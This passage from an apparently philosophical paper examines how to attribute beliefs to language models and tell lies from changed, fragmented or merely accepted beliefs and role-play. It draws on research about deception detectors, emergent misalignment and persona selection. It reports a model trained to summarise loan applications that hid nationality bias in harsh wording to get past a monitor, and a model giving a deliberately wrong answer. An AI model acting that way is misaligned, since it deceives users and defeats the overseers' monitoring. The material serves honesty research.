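| If p is false | 0.7² + 0.5² = 0.74 | 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72 |

Joyce proved that every incoherent set of credences has a coherent rival that scores better in this way. A system that aims at the truth should therefore have coherent credences.

It is hard to tell from a model's answers whether it is failing to meet this norm, because incoherent answers may mean that the model is irrational or that it has faithfully learned contradictory text. In related work, Hofweber and colleagues trained a model from scratch on data whose coherence they controlled, and found that its probabilities seemed to reflect how incoherent the data were.

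The formula has a more basic limitation for research on honesty. Hofweber and colleagues say that it measures only "revealed belief" and doesn't work for models that can lie. Once a user has denied p, the agreeable model may give nearly all the probability to "no". The model's credence in p, as measured by the formula, would then be close to 0 even if its private notes affirm p. Relying on the formula therefore amounts to assuming that interpretation B is right. An interpretivist can still use this credence, but only as one piece of behaviour to explain along with the notes, bets and advice.

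### Graded belief in minimal cognitive agents

Dennett accepted that a sophisticated chess computer could have beliefs, because we can predict its moves by supposing that it wants to protect its queen. Many philosophers find this too generous. In *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, Shevlin (2026) suggests a way to credit language models with beliefs without treating them like people or chess computers, by calling them "minimal cognitive agents". Such agents may have limited states resembling beliefs and desires, even without emotions or sensations.

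On this proposal, belief comes in degrees. A state is more like a typical belief if it responds to evidence, combines freely with other beliefs in reasoning, and carries some emotional weight. Human beliefs vary in these ways too. People with the Capgras delusion are convinced that an impostor has replaced a relative, but they tend not to work out who did it or why. The philosopher Andy Egan places such delusions between belief and imagination. A language model's states cover most subjects that people write about and can combine to produce new ideas, whereas a chess computer's states guide only its chess. But many of the beliefs a model forms in conversation disappear when the conversation ends.

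These grades differ from credences. A credence measures how confident a system is that p is true, while Shevlin's dimensions measure how much the state resembles a belief. A model could give p a credence of 0.99 and still hardly use p in its reasoning.

Shevlin also argues that the label of deceit should depend on stable patterns across contexts, not one-off oddities. When Anthropic had its model Claude run a vending machine business, Claude said it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It had no way to do this. The statement was neither an honest mistake nor a lie, unless other behaviour points to a stable belief that it had a body or to a goal that the pretence served. The agreeable model's false statements are different because they fit a pattern that predicts its notes, bets and advice. Shevlin doesn't say how to combine the dimensions into a single score,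 so a developer would still have to decide how belief-like a state must be before contradicting it counts as lying.

### Interpretivism and the four requirements

Interpretivism meets the requirement of independence if the interpreter leaves out the statement she is judging and bases her interpretation on the rest of the model's behaviour, as in the 20 tests. She has to leave it out deliberately, because the best interpretation of everything the model does would also cover that statement. The formula for credence doesn't meet the requirement if she applies it in the same context as the statement, because she is then inferring the model's belief from the answer she is judging.

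When the best interpretations in a mixed case are equally good but attribute different beliefs to the model, the account gives a clear reason for saying that the model has no belief. The developer still has to distinguish a real tie from a shortage of tests. If A and B had each scored 15 out of 20, she should have looked for new tests on which their predictions differed before concluding that the model had no belief.

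Under interpretivism, beliefs belong to whatever the interpretation makes sense of, which could be a whole network, a single session, or a character. A character is sometimes easier to interpret than the network that produces it. If two of these are equally easy to interpret, interpretivism doesn't determine whose beliefs should count when the developer judges a statement.

The developer can see what training has changed by comparing the best interpretations of the model before and after it. Suppose she trains the agreeable model to stop telling users that vitamin C prevents colds. If its notes, bets and advice still fit a belief in p, she has changed what it says but not its belief. If she instead trained it in the opposite direction, by rewarding it for always denying p, it might start to deny p in its notes and bets as well. It could have changed its mind, or it could still believe p and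 have learned to please the developer who reads its notes. To find out which, she would need new tests of a kind that the training never rewarded.

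## When a model's answers conflict across contexts

A model that agrees with every user contradicts itself across conversations. It may be lying or changing its mind, but conflicting answers can have other causes, which a hypothetical case will help distinguish. Let p be the true claim that the Great Wall of China cannot be seen with the naked eye from the Moon. The opposite is a popular myth. A developer tests a model on p 100 times in each of four contexts. In three of them, she also applies a truth probe, which scores p from 0 (false) to 1 (true).

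| Context | What the model does | Probe's average score for p |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral questions | affirms p in 97 of 100 answers | 0.9 |
| Tourist brochures | affirms p in 30 of 100 brochures | 0.6 |
| Role-plays as a boastful tour guide | affirms p in 5 of 100 replies | 0.7 |
| Practical tasks, such as marking school quizzes | relies on p in 80 of 100 tasks | no reading |

In every other trial the model says or assumes that the Wall is visible from the Moon.

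### Six possible explanations

The brochures are the most troubling, because tourists may take them as fact. There are at least six reasons why the model might write in a brochure that the Wall is visible:

- A lie: it believes p, but writes the opposite to attract visitors.
- A changed belief: something in the request leads it to believe that the Wall is visible.
- Fragmentation: it holds both beliefs, and each guides it only in some contexts.
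- Acceptance without belief: it treats the myth as true for the purpose of planning the brochure.
- A conditioned response: training has taught it to produce this line whenever it writes for tourists, whatever it believes.
- No settled belief: its answers depend on details that have nothing to do with the Wall or the Moon.

The role-plays may need a different explanation from the brochures, since a model that plays a boastful guide may only be pretending. The explanations also lead to different predictions about what the model will do next, so the developer can design tests to tell them apart.

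### Lies and changed beliefs

Researchers who study deception often establish what a model believes in one context and assume that it keeps the belief in another. If the model says the opposite in the second context, they count the statement as a lie. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that this assumption can be wrong, because the new context may have changed the belief.

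In their main example, Smith and colleagues told Google's model Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model. They then found it very hard to make Gemini give up the claim, though it did when they presented convincing evidence or used prompts that came close to a jailbreak (a prompt designed to defeat a model's training). They compared this with prompts from the MASK benchmark, one of which casts the model as a secret service agent guarding documents beneath the White House. After those prompts, Gemini almost always returned to its real identity when they told it to stop role-playing and asked about itself. They suggest that plausibility may explain the difference, since all four models they asked rated the Qwen prompts far more plausible than the MASK ones.

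Gemini might just have been obeying its instructions. Smith and colleagues doubt this because the instruction "Pretend you are Qwen" did not have the same effect. The difference is some evidence against obedience, but it isn't conclusive, because an obedient model would also stop pretending more readily than it would give up an identity that its instructions state as fact.

To tell a lie from a changed belief, the developer can remove the motive for lying and keep the rest of the context. Once the model has written a brochure, she tells it that the job is finished and asks it to mark a pupil's quiz in the same conversation. It should mark the myth as wrong if it wrote the myth only to attract visitors, and as right if the request changed its belief. A task is better than a direct question because, as Smith and colleagues point out, a model that is keeping up a lie may also lie when questioned.

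Some research skips this step when it uses the word "belief". *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) defines a belief shift as any change in what a model says it believes, or in which action it chooses, after it reads further context. The context can be an attempt at persuasion or just material the model reads during a task. A model that starts lying has shifted its belief by this definition, so the definition is useful for detecting a conflict but can't explain it.

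### Conditioned responses

A false statement can mislead people even if the speaker doesn't intend it to. Smith and colleagues adapt a scale of deception that Robert Mitchell and Nicholas Thompson developed for animals in 1986. The lowest level is passive deception, such as a stick insect's camouflage. Conditioned deception is a response to circumstances, as when an opossum plays dead or a dog learns that whining at the door gets it into the garden. Complex deception requires acting in order to affect someone else's mind, as a poker player does when bluffing.

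A dog's whining may make its owner think it needs the toilet, but the dog may have learned only that whining opens the door. Smith and colleagues suggest watching what the dog does when the owner is clearly sceptical. If it whines just as before, it is probably not trying to influence what the owner believes. They think a model that researchers have trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably not trying to influence what those users believe either.

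Real cases are harder to classify. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications for another copy of itself, which made the decisions. The training rewarded bias against certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. The model could have been hiding its reasons deliberately, or it could have learned a habit of using harsh wording without representing why it worked. Smith and colleagues think the habit is more likely because the training was so narrow.

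In another test, a user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, says the right answer will help build a biological weapon, and demands a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. This explanation would have defeated any attempt to fool the user. Smith and colleagues suggest that Gemma's response was a compromise between refusing and giving only a letter, as the user had demanded.

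In the Great Wall case, the developer can change what the readers know, for example by asking for a brochure for retired astronauts, who would know the myth is false. A model that includes the myth to attract visitors should now leave it out, while a model conditioned to respond to the word "brochure" should still include it. Even if it does, the model might still believe p. People who feel terrible say "fine, thanks" out of habit, and it isn't obvious that they are lying. Smith and colleagues add another possibility, that training with a trigger teaches a model that the trigger changes which answer is right.

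### Fragmentation

Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, start from ordinary lapses of memory. Jack can't remember who lives in apartment 23-H. But if someone asks how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he immediately replies that she is the person in 23-H. He can use the information for some purposes but not others. Elga and Rayo describe people like Jack with an access table, which lists the information a person can use immediately in each kind of situation.

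The rows of an access table can also contradict each other. In another of their examples, a witness confidently picks men with thin, bearded faces out of police line-ups, but helps a sketch artist to draw a fat man without a beard. If she were uncertain about the beard, she would hesitate, and she doesn't. Saying that she believes both things isn't enough either, because that would also be true of a witness who picked out beardless men and described a bearded one, and who would therefore behave differently in every line-up. An access table distinguishes the two witnesses because it shows which information guides which task.

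A similar table for the Great Wall model might list p for neutral questions and practical tasks, and the myth for brochures and role-plays. In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (Elga and Rayo, 2021), each row contains degrees of belief, so the model could have a high credence in p when it answers questions and a low credence in p when it writes for tourists.

With enough rows, an access table could fit any behaviour. A developer could excuse every lie about a dangerous drug by adding a row for customers who ask about that drug. Elga and Rayo therefore want the rows to be fine enough to account for as much of a person's rational behaviour as possible, but coarse enough to describe it fairly systematically. A row for all brochures might pass this test, but a row only for brochures about the Great Wall would look suspicious if the model got every other fact right when writing for tourists.

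Elga and Rayo would ascribe the belief that p only if the whole table predicts enough of the behaviour that people associate with it, so having p in one row isn't enough. This is close to Schwitzgebel's position and allows for his in-between cases. Elga and Rayo's tables don't describe the mechanism behind the behaviour, so a representationalist would still want to know whether the model stores two contradictory beliefs or retrieves a single one unreliably.

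The developer can help distinguish fragmentation from a changed belief by asking a neutral question, requesting a brochure and then repeating the question in the same conversation. If the request changed the model's belief, the answer to the repeated question should reflect that change. A fragmented model should answer p again as soon as the question is repeated, without any new evidence.

A lying model would also go back to p, so the developer has to look at how the model writes the brochure too. She could give it a page of quotations to choose from, including an astronaut's remark that the Wall was invisible from the Moon. A lying model still has access to p as it writes, and can use it to recognize that the remark would expose the lie and leave it out. If p is inaccessible to the model in this context, it has no such reason to leave the remark out, and may print it beside the myth.

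### Acceptance without belief

The couple who budgeted for the highest possible building costs accepted a figure they didn't believe. Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, argues that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept a claim in one context and not in another. He distinguishes this from supposing or pretending that the claim is true. He holds that belief does not depend on context in this way. If someone offered the couple a bet on the final cost, they would stop relying on the highest estimates and reason from what they believed. In another of Bratman's examples, a man's close friend is accused of a terrible crime. Out of loyalty, the man may take his friend's innocence for granted when he plans a dinner party, but he shouldn't do so if he sits on the jury.

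Other philosophers use "acceptance" more broadly. In *Doxastic Deliberation*, Shah and Velleman (2005) apply it to any way of regarding a claim as true, including assuming and imagining. For them, belief is the kind of acceptance that is regulated for truth.

The bet could serve as a test, because a model that merely accepts the myth should bet on p even while working on a brochure. But a bet could also activate a different fragment of the model's beliefs. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) describes a more general method, which is to vary the evidence and the practical stakes, because belief responds to evidence, whereas acceptance also responds to the stakes.

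In the Great Wall case, the developer could look at the model's private plans for the brochure, since a lie would affect only what it tells other people. If the plans include a picture of the Wall as seen from the Moon, she might add astronauts' reports to the model's instructions, or warn it that the client will have to pay for a reprint if the brochure contains a mistake. If the warning alone makes the model drop the picture, it was probably accepting the myth for convenience. If the warning makes no difference but the reports do, belief is the better explanation.

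Friedman and Duede use the same distinction to criticise probes. A state of acceptance also influences what a model writes, can occur across many subjects and has to be fairly coherent. It could therefore meet much the same conditions as a belief, and a probe that detects one may detect the other. They raise a similar problem for fragmentation, because a fragmented system has to be observed in many contexts to find out what it believes.

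This is a strong objection to relying on a single reading, but it doesn't rule out using probes in a wider study. The developer could take a reading in every context, before and after she changes the evidence or the stakes. Friedman and Duede say that designing suitable data for this would be a research task in itself, but that doesn't show it's impossible.

Some philosophers doubt that acceptance is a separate state. Paglieri, in *Acceptance as Conditional Disposition*, argues that beliefs and goals are enough to explain the couple's behaviour. The couple believe very high costs are unlikely but possible, and they want to avoid financial trouble. Similarly, the man wants to be loyal when planning the dinner party and to reach the truth when serving on the jury, and his belief about his friend can be the same in both places.

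Honesty doesn't depend much on whether Bratman or Paglieri is right. Both agree that the couple don't believe the costs will be at the top of the range, so on either view the couple would be lying if they told their bank that the costs were certain to be that high. Similarly, accepting a myth while planning a brochure doesn't make it honest to print the myth as a fact.

### No settled belief

Even if the model affirms p in 97 of 100 neutral answers, that consistency is not enough to show that it has a settled belief in that context. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found 995 questions that Qwen3-30B answered correctly in all 30 attempts. When they added misleading context, its accuracy on these questions fell to 33.8%. For example, the model always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but changed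 its answer after reading that several other AI agents favoured Jacob Palis.

Xu and colleagues propose a measure that also takes account of related facts, which they call Neighbor-Consistency Belief. It combines the model's accuracy on the original question, q*, with its accuracy on m neighbouring questions, q₁ to q_m:

$$S_{\mathrm{NCB}} = \hat{p}(q^*) \times \prod_{i=1}^{m} \hat{p}(q_i)^{1/m}.$$

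Here p̂ is the share of attempts in which the model answers correctly. The neighbours of p might include how wide the Wall is, how far away the Moon is, and what astronauts have reported seeing. Suppose the model is right 97% of the time about p, and 90%, 90%, 80% and 50% of the time about four neighbours. Its score is 0.97 × (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5)^(1/4), or about 0.73. If its accuracy on the neighbours were 90%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the score would drop to about 0.26, although its answers about p would be just as consistent.

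To test the measure, Xu and colleagues built a set of 2,000 facts with about eight neighbours each. Among the facts that four models had answered correctly every time, they compared the 35% with the highest scores to the 35% with the lowest. Under pressure from other agents, the models lost between 11% and 19% of their accuracy on the high-scoring facts and between 23% and 29% on the low-scoring ones. So the measure helps predict which answers models will keep under pressure, though they often abandon even high-scoring ones.

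The models may not have changed their beliefs every time they changed their answers. When Xu and colleagues asked Qwen3-30B to reconsider its answers to low-scoring questions, its loss shrank from 28.8% to 16.0%, which suggests that it often still had the right information. The measure also counts only correct answers. A model with coherent false beliefs about the Wall would get a low score, so a low score doesn't show that a model lacks settled beliefs.

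A developer can easily mistake an unsettled model for a fragmented one. To tell them apart, the developer can vary irrelevant details within a single context. Suppose the model affirms p in 30 brochures and the myth in 70. If the 30 are mostly for schools and the 70 mostly for honeymooners, an access table with a separate row for each kind of brochure would explain the split. If the answer depends on whether the request says "leaflet" or "pamphlet", the model probably has no settled belief about p when it writes brochures, even if it has one in other contexts.

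Another way to test stability is to change what a model, or a probe, is supposed to count as true. *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called P-StaT. The study used sixteen open models, none with more than 14 billion parameters, along with true statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words, and two kinds of statement about things that don't exist. Some of these came from well-known fiction, such as the claim that Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean. Others were newly invented, such as the claim that Norminsk is in Jamoates.

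In one experiment, Dies and colleagues trained a probe to recognise true statements, then retrained it with the invented or fictional statements labelled as true. In the other, they placed 100 such statements before a question asking the model to judge a real fact. Both times, they counted how many true statements went from "true" to "not true".

| Subject | Probe: invented | Probe: fictional | Prompt: invented | Prompt: fictional |
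|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 2.1% | 0.4% | 36.3% | 26.1% |
| Medicines | 4.5% | 0.6% | 27.1% | 24.6% |
| Word meanings | 32.7% | 4.1% | 21.4% | 18.4% |

Unfamiliar statements destabilized models' beliefs more than familiar fiction did in every comparison. Dies and colleagues conclude that familiarity is an important sign of how stable a model's beliefs are.

Retraining moved the boundary the probe drew between true and untrue statements, but the models' activations stayed the same, so the probe results don't show that any model's beliefs changed. A researcher who sorts odd statements differently may therefore get a different list of a model's beliefs. The prompting results do show a change in the models' answers, and it is larger than the percentages suggest. The models had called only about 61% of the true statements about cities "true" to begin with, so they withdrew about 59% of those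 judgements after reading about invented places. But a model that calls so few simple facts true may have trouble with the format of the question.

More capable models are steadier in some ways. Smolin and Wilder found that framing effects, where changing the presentation changes the answer, were much weaker in the most capable models they tested. Size alone may not explain this. In *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026) studied whether a model's beliefs stay consistent as a text gets longer. They wrote multiple-choice questions on which every option was acceptable, so that skill at finding the right answer would not affect the result. Larger models were not consistently better, but further training on code and mathematics helped.

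### Representations that drift during a conversation

A representationalist might hope that a model's internal state stays fixed while its answers vary. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found that it often doesn't. They trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to separate right from wrong answers to general questions, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space. For each set of questions they then calculated a margin:

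$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \big[\phi(q_i, a_i^{+}) - \phi(q_i, a_i^{-})\big].$$

Here φ is the probe's score before it is turned into a probability, a⁺ is the right answer to a question and a⁻ is the wrong one. If the right answer scores 2 and the wrong one scores −1, the question adds 3 to the margin. If the scores swap, it adds −3. A negative margin means the probe gives wrong answers higher scores than right ones on average.

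Lampinen and colleagues made the margin negative with a short prompt that told the model it was "opposite day" and gave two examples of reversed answers. The probe might have been tracking which answer the model was supposed to give, so they trained a new one that also worked on opposite day. Then they replayed two conversations to the model as if it had taken part in them. In one, an AI discusses its own consciousness, and in the other, an AI explains the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god.

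The new probe still worked on general science questions, but its margin became negative on questions about the conversation's topic. The model's answers followed the same pattern. After the conversation about chakras, its accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 77.8% to 0%, while its accuracy on general questions fell only from 99% to 95%.

Lampinen and colleagues then had the model take both sides of an argument about whether it was conscious. The representation flipped back and forth as the model changed sides. This works like the order test for fragmentation. The reading kept returning to where it had been, which counts against a lasting change of belief. The representation also changed much less when the model only wrote a science-fiction story on the topic. Lampinen and colleagues think the model's representations adapt to the role it is playing, without any deeper change in what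 it knows or believes.

They tested only a few conversations and took their readings after the answers were written, so they could not easily check whether the representations caused anything. Even so, their result affects how to interpret the probe's score of 0.6 in the Great Wall brochures. The model may have become less sure of p, or the probe may no longer track truth on this topic. Checking the probe on general facts would not be enough, since in their conversations the representations of general facts stayed stable while those about the topic flipped. The developer should also check the probe on facts about the Wall that a brochure has no reason to distort, such as which country it is in.

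### The Great Wall under the three accounts

A dispositionalist asks whether the model matches the pattern for believing p closely enough. Nobody thinks that belief is simply an average, but averages show how much depends on which contexts count. If all four count equally, the model behaves like a believer 53% of the time. If the developer excuses the brochures and the role-plays, the figure is 88.5%:

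$$\frac{97+30+5+80}{4} = 53, \qquad \frac{97+80}{2} = 88.5.$$

At 53% the model looks like an in-between case, and at 88.5% it looks like a believer with occasional lapses. The model's behaviour is the same in both calculations, and only the choice of contexts differs, so the developer needs an independent reason for each excuse. She could ask for brochures on behalf of a client who rewards accuracy and dislikes myths. If the model then affirms p in nearly all of them, the wish to attract visitors explains the original 70 failures, and she can excuse them. If it still affirms p in only about 30, she has to count the brochures and excuse only the role-plays, which gives an average of 69%.

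A representationalist would start with the probe's scores. All three are above 0.5, which suggests that the model represents p as true even when it denies p. The scores also don't seem to just reflect what the model is going to say, because the model denies p most often in the role-plays, but the score is lowest in the brochures.

The average of 0.6 may hide an important difference, however. The probe might give p about 0.6 in every brochure. Or it might give 0.95 in the 30 brochures that affirm p and 0.45 in the 70 that deny it, which produces the same average:

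$$0.3 \times 0.95 + 0.7 \times 0.45 = 0.6.$$

If the score is the same in every brochure, the model's internal state doesn't vary with what it writes, as one would expect if it were lying. A score that changes with what the model writes fits a changed or unsettled belief better. The developer also has no readings from the practical tasks, where she could best see whether the model uses the state. She could edit the state to represent the myth as true and check whether the model stops relying on p when it marks quizzes.

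Interpretivists look for the combination of beliefs and goals that correctly predicts the most behavior. If the model believed p and always said what it believed, it would affirm or rely on p in all 400 trials, and this prediction is right in 212 of them. If the model believed p but wrote whatever suited the job, it would state the myth in brochures and role-plays and affirm or rely on p everywhere else, and this prediction is right in 97 + 70 + 95 + 80 = 342 trials. But a fragmented model that sincerely believed the myth in brochures and role-plays would behave the same way, so that interpretation is also right in 342 trials.

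Smith and colleagues, who define belief by how well it predicts behaviour, explain why such ties are common with language models. We can usually guess that an animal wants food, safety or a mate, and work out its beliefs from what it does. We know much less about what a language model wants, if it wants anything. Its beliefs also change easily with context, and almost all it does in a conversation is say things. When a person's words and actions conflict, we have a reason to trust the actions, but we have no such reason to favour one of two conflicting statements. The 80 tasks are therefore valuable evidence, although a quiz mark is still only text unless something depends on it.

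| Account | Conclusion from the results so far | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Dispositionalism | The model believes p if independent motives excuse the brochures and role-plays. If they don't, it is between believing and not believing. | Brochures for a client who rewards accuracy, and an explanation of the 20 tasks in which the model relied on the myth |
| Representationalism | The model probably represents p as true when it answers neutral questions. The brochure score is too ambiguous to show whether it still does so there. | Separate scores for brochures that affirm and deny p, checks on other facts about the Wall, and an edit that shows whether the tasks depend on the state |
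| Interpretivism | The model either believes p and writes what the job requires, or has fragmented beliefs. The two interpretations predict equally well. | Tests in the middle of writing a brochure, such as a choice of quotations or a bet on p, where the two interpretations predict different behaviour |

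## The model's beliefs and its characters' beliefs

When the Great Wall model makes a false boast while playing a tour guide, the developer can excuse it as role-play only if the guide's own beliefs don't count. In a simpler case, a user asks a model to play Aristotle, who held that the Earth stands still at the centre of the universe. The user then asks whether the Earth moves, and the model says it does not. The answer is false, but whether it is a lie or a sincere mistake depends on whether it has to match the model's belief or the character's.

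### Four candidates for the believer

| Candidate | What it is | Its belief about the Earth | The answer is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trained network | The weights that serve every user | It moves, if the weights store what most of the training texts taught | a lie |
| The default assistant | The character that replies when nobody has asked for another one | It moves, as the assistant consistently says | a lie |
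| The character being played | Aristotle | It stands still | sincere but mistaken |
| The single conversation | The model as it runs on this one exchange | This depends on the rest of the exchange | either |

Suppose the same conversation began with the model using the Earth's rotation to work out when a satellite would pass over Athens. That calculation is good evidence of a belief that the Earth moves, and the later answer contradicts that belief. If the conversation instead began with Aristotle and every inference in it followed his physics, the answer looks sincere.

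Honesty depends on the speaker's beliefs, so anyone who judges Aristotle's answer by the assistant's beliefs has to explain why the assistant counts as the speaker.

### Role-play and the Persona Selection Model

In 2023, Murray Shanahan and two co-authors argued that role-play is a better way to understand chatbots than attributing human mental states to them. In the simple version of their account, the model plays a single character. In the subtler version, it keeps many possible characters open, and the text so far narrows the range. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, note that this could be read as denying that there is any individual to hold beliefs. On this reading, the model is too unlike an agent, and the characters are temporary products of a performance.

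On the role-play view, the assistant is a character just as Aristotle is, so its claim that the Earth orbits the Sun is as much a line in a performance as his claim that the Earth stands still. A character can still lie within the play, as Iago does to Othello, but it is harder to say when the performance itself is dishonest. Dung and Thormann (2026) add that researchers who explain a model's deception as role-play use the word in many, possibly contradictory, ways. One researcher might mean that the model knows the truth and pretends otherwise. Another might mean that the model only produces text in a certain style, without knowledge or pretence, in which case it would have no knowledge for a lie to contradict.

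The Persona Selection Model gives the Assistant a more important part. According to Marks and colleagues, pre-training teaches a network a probability distribution over characters, and post-training treats each training example as evidence about which of them the Assistant is. If h is a hypothesis about the Assistant, x a request and y the reply that training rewards, this is Bayes' rule:

$$\Pr(h \mid x, y) = \frac{\Pr(y \mid x, h)\,\Pr(h)}{\sum_{h'} \Pr(y \mid x, h')\,\Pr(h')}.$$

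Suppose the network starts out 98% confident that the Assistant is a careful programmer and gives a 2% chance to its being malicious. A careful programmer answers an ordinary request with insecure code 1% of the time, and a malicious one does so 50% of the time. After one training example with insecure code, the probability of malice rises from 2% to about 51%:

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.02}{0.5 \times 0.02 + 0.01 \times 0.98} \approx 0.51.$$

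Marks and colleagues use this to explain emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, becomes harmful in unrelated ways and may generate text about wanting to hurt people. If the request explicitly asks for insecure code, a malicious programmer and a well-meaning one would both write it, so the example is not evidence of malice. Models trained on examples with such requests do not become broadly misaligned.

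Training can select beliefs in the same way. After researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, it also said that the United States has 38 states, as someone in the nineteenth century might have. Post-training also leaves a range of possible Assistants, which each conversation narrows further. "What the Assistant believes" must therefore mean what most of these Assistants believe. They surely agree that the Earth moves, but they may share no belief on a disputed question.

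Marks and colleagues also discuss a character in a story who says that water boils at 50°C. The author may know better and want the character to make a mistake, may share the mistake, or may be using the digits as part of a coded message to readers. If a network could use a character for a separate purpose, as in the last case, it could deceive users even though the character was sincere, and the network's own beliefs would matter a great deal.

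Whether networks have such purposes is an open question. At one extreme, the "shoggoth" view, named after an alien creature, holds that the network has its own goals and wears the Assistant as a mask. At the other, the network is like an operating system, which runs the Assistant without wanting anything. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a user's message about a coin toss. Heads would give the Assistant a harmless probability puzzle, and tails a request to help poison a city's water. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, while its base model usually gave each about an even chance across variants of the test. The Assistant's preferences seem to have influenced text that the Assistant wasn't supposed to be writing. Marks and colleagues don't think such evidence settles much, and it doesn't suggest a hidden agent whose beliefs differ from the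 Assistant's.

### Chalmers on what users address

Chalmers's *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025) approaches the matter from the user's side. He avoids the dispute over whether models really have beliefs by speaking of quasi-beliefs. A system has a quasi-belief that p if someone could interpret its behaviour as that of a believer in p. Interpretivists define belief this way, but Chalmers does not claim that the definition captures real belief. Congdon's *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) quotes Chalmers's admission that a system needs little to have quasi-beliefs. Even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has quasi-beliefs about the shape of a flat.

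Chalmers then asks what has the quasi-beliefs that users encounter. According to Beckmann and Butlin, he rejects the model itself because it is an abstract function that stays the same throughout a conversation, and because it behaves too differently across conversations to have one coherent set of beliefs. He also rejects a particular machine, because a company may process one message in New York and the next in Texas, and each machine also serves many other users. A "virtual instance", the model as it runs on one conversation across whatever machines, avoids these problems. But it is tied to one model, and a company can switch models partway through a conversation.

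He therefore settles on the thread, a series of instances that each inherit the conversation so far from the one before. *Are LLMs Persisting Interlocutors?* recounts his comparison with an Amazon shopping cart, which is spread over hardware around the world but is still a real cart that keeps its contents.

Congdon objects that a single prompt can reverse a model's quasi-beliefs, so they may be no more than predictions of what fits the context. If a user asks the model to play a villain halfway through a conversation, it is unclear whether the thread's quasi-beliefs have changed or a new interlocutor has replaced it. An interpretivist can instead say that the thread keeps its earlier quasi-beliefs and wants to do as the user asked. This explanation works well when a user asks the model to play Aristotle, since the request explains the change, but less well when a model drifts into a character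 that nobody requested.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch rejects every candidate for a lasting believer. A model computes its text one small piece at a time, and Birch argues that only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect these steps. If that is right, no believer lasts long enough to finish the sentence about the Earth. Beckmann and Butlin reply that a model also stores intermediate results at every step and draws on them later. In Llama 3 70B, a prediction that follows 100 earlier pieces of text draws on 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 separate links to them, each carrying 128 numbers. A defender of Birch could answer that the model could recompute these results from the transcript. But people's memories would be no less real if someone could reconstruct them from a diary, and earlier processing does directly shape later processing through these links.

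Beckmann and Butlin prefer the virtual instance to the thread, even though it means that switching models brings in a second mind. They also defend two candidates based on characters, a persona within one conversation and a persona that a model takes on across many. They argue that coherent, repeatable personas are more than a manner of speaking because researchers can now find their internal basis.

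Their proposal matters for tests of honesty that compare answers from separate conversations, because a recurring persona can span those conversations while a thread can't. Beckmann and Butlin allow that the right answer may depend on the purpose, so a researcher could use threads to study memory and the recurring Assistant to study honesty.

### Fifteen characters with outdated beliefs

If a model playing Aristotle came to represent it as true that the Earth does not move, the character's belief would be more than something the model says in the role. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, looked for such changes using 15 characters. Ten were real people, including Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and Richard Nixon, and five were types, such as a Victorian spiritualist.

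For each character they wrote 120 outdated beliefs, which are false but which the character would probably have accepted. One of Darwin's was that light waves travel through an invisible "aether". They also wrote 120 plain falsehoods on similar topics, which the character would have rejected. Since both sets are false, a difference between them should reflect the character's outlook. The main experiments used Llama 3.3 70B, and the researchers repeated the central ones on the much smaller Qwen 3 8B. They changed the models in five ways:

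- **System prompt:** instructions described the character's identity, period, style and limits of knowledge.
- **In-context learning:** the conversation began with up to 32 questions and first-person answers about the character's life, without an explicit name.
- **Persona fine-tuning:** the model trained on 300 replies in character.
- **Open Character Training:** the model learned to prefer replies that fit a short written account of the character's voice and worldview, then trained on descriptions of itself that it had written in character.
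- **Emergent misalignment:** the model trained on bad medical advice. It played no historical figure and served as a comparison.

Most of these changes clearly had the intended effect on outward behavior. When asked who it was, Llama answered as the character every time with a system prompt, 98.4% of the time after persona fine-tuning, and only 50.4% of the time with in-context learning, even when given all 32 facts. The misaligned Llama gave harmful answers to 6% of open-ended questions, compared with none before training.

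Sturgeon and colleagues then measured the models with a truth probe. They rescaled its scores so that the average false statement got 0 and the average true one got 1. If p(s) is the probe's score for a statement s, and F and T are its average scores for false and true statements, then

$$z(s) = \frac{p(s) - F}{T - F}, \qquad \text{lift} = z_{\text{after}}(s) - z_{\text{before}}(s).$$

Suppose F is −2, T is 2, and training moves the aether claim's score from −1 to 0. Its rescaled score then goes from 0.25 to 0.5. This lift of 0.25 is a quarter of the distance from typical falsehood to typical truth.

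There were also two tests of behaviour. In the challenge test, the researchers made the model assert a false claim and then replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." An automated judge recorded whether the model stood by the claim. In the reasoning test, they asked a further question whose answer depended on the claim. The results for Llama were:

| Training | Shift on the probe | Claims defended | Consistent reasoning |
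|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | 0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

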